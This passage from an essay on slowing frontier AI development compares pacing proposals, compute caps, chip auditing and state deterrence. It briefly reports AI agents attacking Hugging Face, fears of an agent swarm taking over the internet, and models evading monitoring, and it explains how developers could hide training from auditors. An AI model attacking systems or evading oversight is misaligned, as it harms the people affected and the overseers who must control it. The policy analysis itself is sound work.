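| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
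| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Hostility between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. (When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams can slightly lower the risk, because an unskilled team that takes chances is less likely to win.) Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, merging projects, and agreeing to cut safety less than competition would otherwise push teams to.

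Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information about rivals' progress increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. But the calculation assumes that each team decides alone. Companies that want to agree on a limit need to know what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. The result is therefore a better argument against publishing progress when there is no agreement than against inspections that support one.

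The model also assumes that the race ends when one team wins, and that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real AI developers keep overtaking one another, and a developer that wrongly believes its AI is safe may take even more risk than the model predicts. Reducing hostility between developers won't correct that mistake.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

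Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Now he expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such deals difficult.
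3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Evaluators make it possible for rivals to believe a company's later promise to slow down, although their presence alone doesn't slow the company.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

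### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) makes a narrower proposal that is easier to put into numbers. He wants developers to compare their models by pretraining loss, which he reports as log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 50%.

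Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). One possible milestone for crossing a limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring what models write as they reason.

Setting limits this way requires quick decisions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A developer would have needed about 11 months to lower its log-perplexity from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would need only about seven weeks at the new one, much less time than companies usually need to negotiate a standard. The acceleration could be partly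 an artifact of OpenAI's test data, a small set taken from its own code.

Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. The most serious is that loss misses what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time.

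Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text but good at programming or research. They still think a loss limit would be better than nothing, and harder to evade than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

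Finally, Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Comparisons between companies also need care, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 90 on the same passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models seem closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

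Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the dangers but are harder to measure. For example, METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic was so uncertain that a company and its inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether a rule to stop training at a twofold speedup applied.

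### Limits on research

Other proposals restrict the research that produces better models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the figures, and cap the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the total, and the rest goes to safety research and safeguards.

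They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow software progress. If the share of compute for capabilities research falls from 64% to 15% and research labor stays the same, progress slows to about 52% of its former rate. If AI does all the research and the cap also covers the chips it runs on, progress slows to about 23% of its former rate. A cap would therefore have a larger effect as automation increased.

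An alternative to capping the compute used for AI R&D is a deployment lag, under which a company may use only models that are at least, say, six months old to do AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap but would combine the two if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, but they expect a lag to help more in the long term.

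| Proposal | What it measures | Who would check | When a developer would have to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's plan | Safety of models and of the training process | Evaluators inside each company | While safety work or outside checks are unfinished |
| Pachocki's common limits | Loss, with other measurements | Developers, under a shared standard | At the limit, until monitoring reaches an agreed milestone |
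| Compute cap | Share of compute used to make AI more capable | Independent auditors | Whenever that share would exceed the cap |
| Deployment lag | Age or ability of the models doing AI research | Auditors | Until a model is old enough, or permanently above a set ability |

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that people argue about pacing without knowing what it would involve. He expects governments to try it eventually, and fears they will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman has explained three pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff, but getting every frontier developer to agree on one will be harder.

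### Checking what happens on the chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to inspect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Enforcement could work in three steps.

First, governments count the chips by keeping a register. Manufacturers report each sale, and owners report where the chips are and when they resell or scrap them. Inspectors visit some of the sites to check serial numbers against the register.

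Owners then report what the chips do. In a longer version of the compute-cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a database in which a company records every job, including the chip type, hours used, model and purpose. The company converts time on different chips into a common unit and calculates what share went to capabilities research. A government could use the same records to require notice of any training run above a certain size.

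In the last step, auditors look for work that the company has mislabeled or left out. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each of which does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. Together, the chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company claimed that 7% of those hours were idle but secretly used them for training, it could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations. Auditors could check the claim against electricity use, or rerun a sample of the recorded jobs to see whether they give the same results.

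Dean and Larsen don't consider basic auditing reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stricter measures could limit the error to about 6%. But 6% of those 100,000 chips could still perform about 7.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. Such an audit could confirm that a company had moved most of its computing power away from capabilities research, but it couldn't rule out a single large secret training run.

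Undeclared chips are a problem even for rules that don't mention computing power. Lifland points out that a company forbidden to use its newest model for research could run it on computers that nobody monitors. Nearly every form of pacing short of switching off the chips therefore depends on knowing where they are and what they are being used for.

### How dangerous training slips under a fixed threshold

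Governments have often used the size of a training run to decide which developers to regulate. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same number to define the developers it covers. A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below 10^26 operations, many of them far below.

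Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and the number needed falls by a factor of six each year. The table shows how many H100 chips a developer would need to finish the training in 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Chips needed if the fall is only 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 11,500 |
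| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 4,100 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 1,500 |

Inspectors can hardly miss 32,000 chips, but 150 fit in a few rows of an ordinary server room. More dangerous capabilities also drop below the threshold later, after about 15 months for one that takes ten times the threshold today and about 31 months for one that takes a hundred times.

Lowering the threshold by the same factor each year could extend control for only a few years. After three years, the threshold would cover anyone with 150 chips, including many universities and ordinary companies, and after five years, anyone with four. The regulator would also have to know how fast algorithms were improving, and developers keep their best methods secret.

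Controlling chips avoids arguments about the size of any one training run. If careless developers can't buy many chips, they need longer to train a model and can't run many copies of it. But people already own millions of powerful chips, and smugglers can sell more. Each chip also becomes more useful as algorithms improve, so a strict limit would gradually become loose.

The third reply is to slow algorithmic progress. If research limits halved its speed, the operations needed would fall about 2.4-fold a year, and after three years the capability would still take about 2,200 chips. This is the best argument for capping research as well as training runs. If companies stop training larger models but keep improving their methods, capabilities may jump suddenly when the limit ends. Zach Stein-Perlman adds, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, that someone who stole the accumulated methods could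 end the slowdown earlier.

But research limits are hard to enforce outside the large companies. An idea can fit in a short paper, and a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips. Governments could restrict publication, as they do for some weapons research, but that would also hinder safety researchers and make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. None of these measures affects model weights that are already public, because a person who downloads a model has no large training run to report.

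A loss limit doesn't go out of date in the same way, because a better algorithm lowers a model's loss as well as its cost. That is one reason to keep the limit despite Kaplan's objections, though someone would still have to find the small developer and measure its model.

### Sabotage between states

If a country won't accept inspections, others might try to stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. If a state sees that a rival is close to overwhelming AI superiority, it sabotages the rival's project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and then, if those fail, with attacks on data centers. Because every state expects this, none makes an all-out attempt at dominance. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

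Deterrence has the advantage of needing no treaty or trust. It could also make a treaty more attractive, since a government that expects sabotage may prefer to let inspectors see that its project is harmless. Supporters of deterrence recommend agreeing on how far each side will escalate and building data centers away from cities.

Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act before the project is finished, and the project may be hidden. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a bid for dominance, and spies detect 90% of these bids but also raise the alarm about 5% of harmless projects. Only about 27% of the alarms would be real. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, and its rivals might retaliate.

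A state could also hide its chips, spread them over many sites, or keep copies of the weights where no missile could reach them. The falling cost of training makes this easier. Sabotage could delay a project that needs 32,000 chips, but it would do little to stop a capability that any of a thousand groups could train on 150 chips. A government that fears sabotage also has a reason to rush to finish before an attack, which would leave even less time for safety.

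Deterrence may still be possible despite these objections, because states may be afraid to provoke one another even when their spies are unreliable. But it seems much better suited to a race between two governments than to the spread of AI among many developers, and it works best while frontier training still needs enormous data centers.

### Where governments stand

Governments have started to call for human control of AI, but none of the international statements made in late 2026 limits how capable a model may become. On November 9, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate",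 but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

On November 23, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported. A week later, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue the compact while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. At the speed of progress METR estimated for Anthropic, AI capabilities would advance as much during a year of negotiation as they used to in two years.

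The US government prefers voluntary promises. On September 29, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president emphasized working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but in November Trump told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported.

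China's planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements suggest that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, but neither commits China to slowing down. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help keep the two governments from mistaking an accident for an attack, and would give them some practice in sharing information they would rather keep secret.

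### Whether one country can start

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a domestic slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers, and both gain one unit of capability a month. If the Americans halve their speed and the Chinese don't slow down, the Chinese catch up after 12 months. If the Chinese also slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, they catch up after 24 months. Either way, a domestic slowdown gains limited time. How much depends on how far Chinese companies rely on American work. GLM-5.3's rapid progress with little access to Mythos Preview suggests they may rely on it less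 than Lifland and colleagues hope.

According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants to protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips from China, and supports three bills to do so. In the racing model with public information, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the size of the lead and *e* is the hostility between the competitors. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, and greater hostility makes it less careful. If export controls doubled both, the leader's safety level would not change. The controls might still be worthwhile because they limit how many dangerous systems a careless developer can run, but they could make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei also wants.

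### Who gains from a slower frontier

Some critics see pacing as a way for leading AI companies to protect their business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can be dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

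A cap on research could be profitable because it would leave companies with more computing power for paying customers, 2.7 times as much in Larsen and Dean's example. A cap set as a percentage also favors the largest companies. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could still use 150,000 for capabilities research, which is more than the total owned by a rival with 100,000. The leaders would find such a cap easier to accept, but it would also make them harder to challenge.

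Some of Amodei's positions don't fit a purely commercial motive. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't think obeying safety rules should protect a company from lawsuits. In any case, a self-interested company can support a good rule. Lawmakers can reduce the conflict of interest by having people outside the industry write the limits and choose the auditors, and by putting the strictest limits on the companies with the most chips.

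Enforcement could also concentrate power in governments. An agency that can monitor what every large computer does, and order it shut down, could use that power against political opponents or hand it to a favored company. If the limits covered only public releases, companies and governments could keep using stronger models in private while everyone else fell further behind. To reduce these risks, inspectors could check only the quantities they need, such as chip-hours and the size of training runs, and the limits could cover internal use as well. But governments that try to stop smaller training runs have to monitor more ordinary computing.

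Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for racing toward superintelligence to set an example of responsible behavior that he considers "woefully inadequate." Amodei admits that a company can still have some influence through such an example when it isn't in first place. Anthropic could therefore give up its lead without losing all its influence, but the frontier would keep advancing at nearly the same speed unless OpenAI and its other rivals slowed down too.
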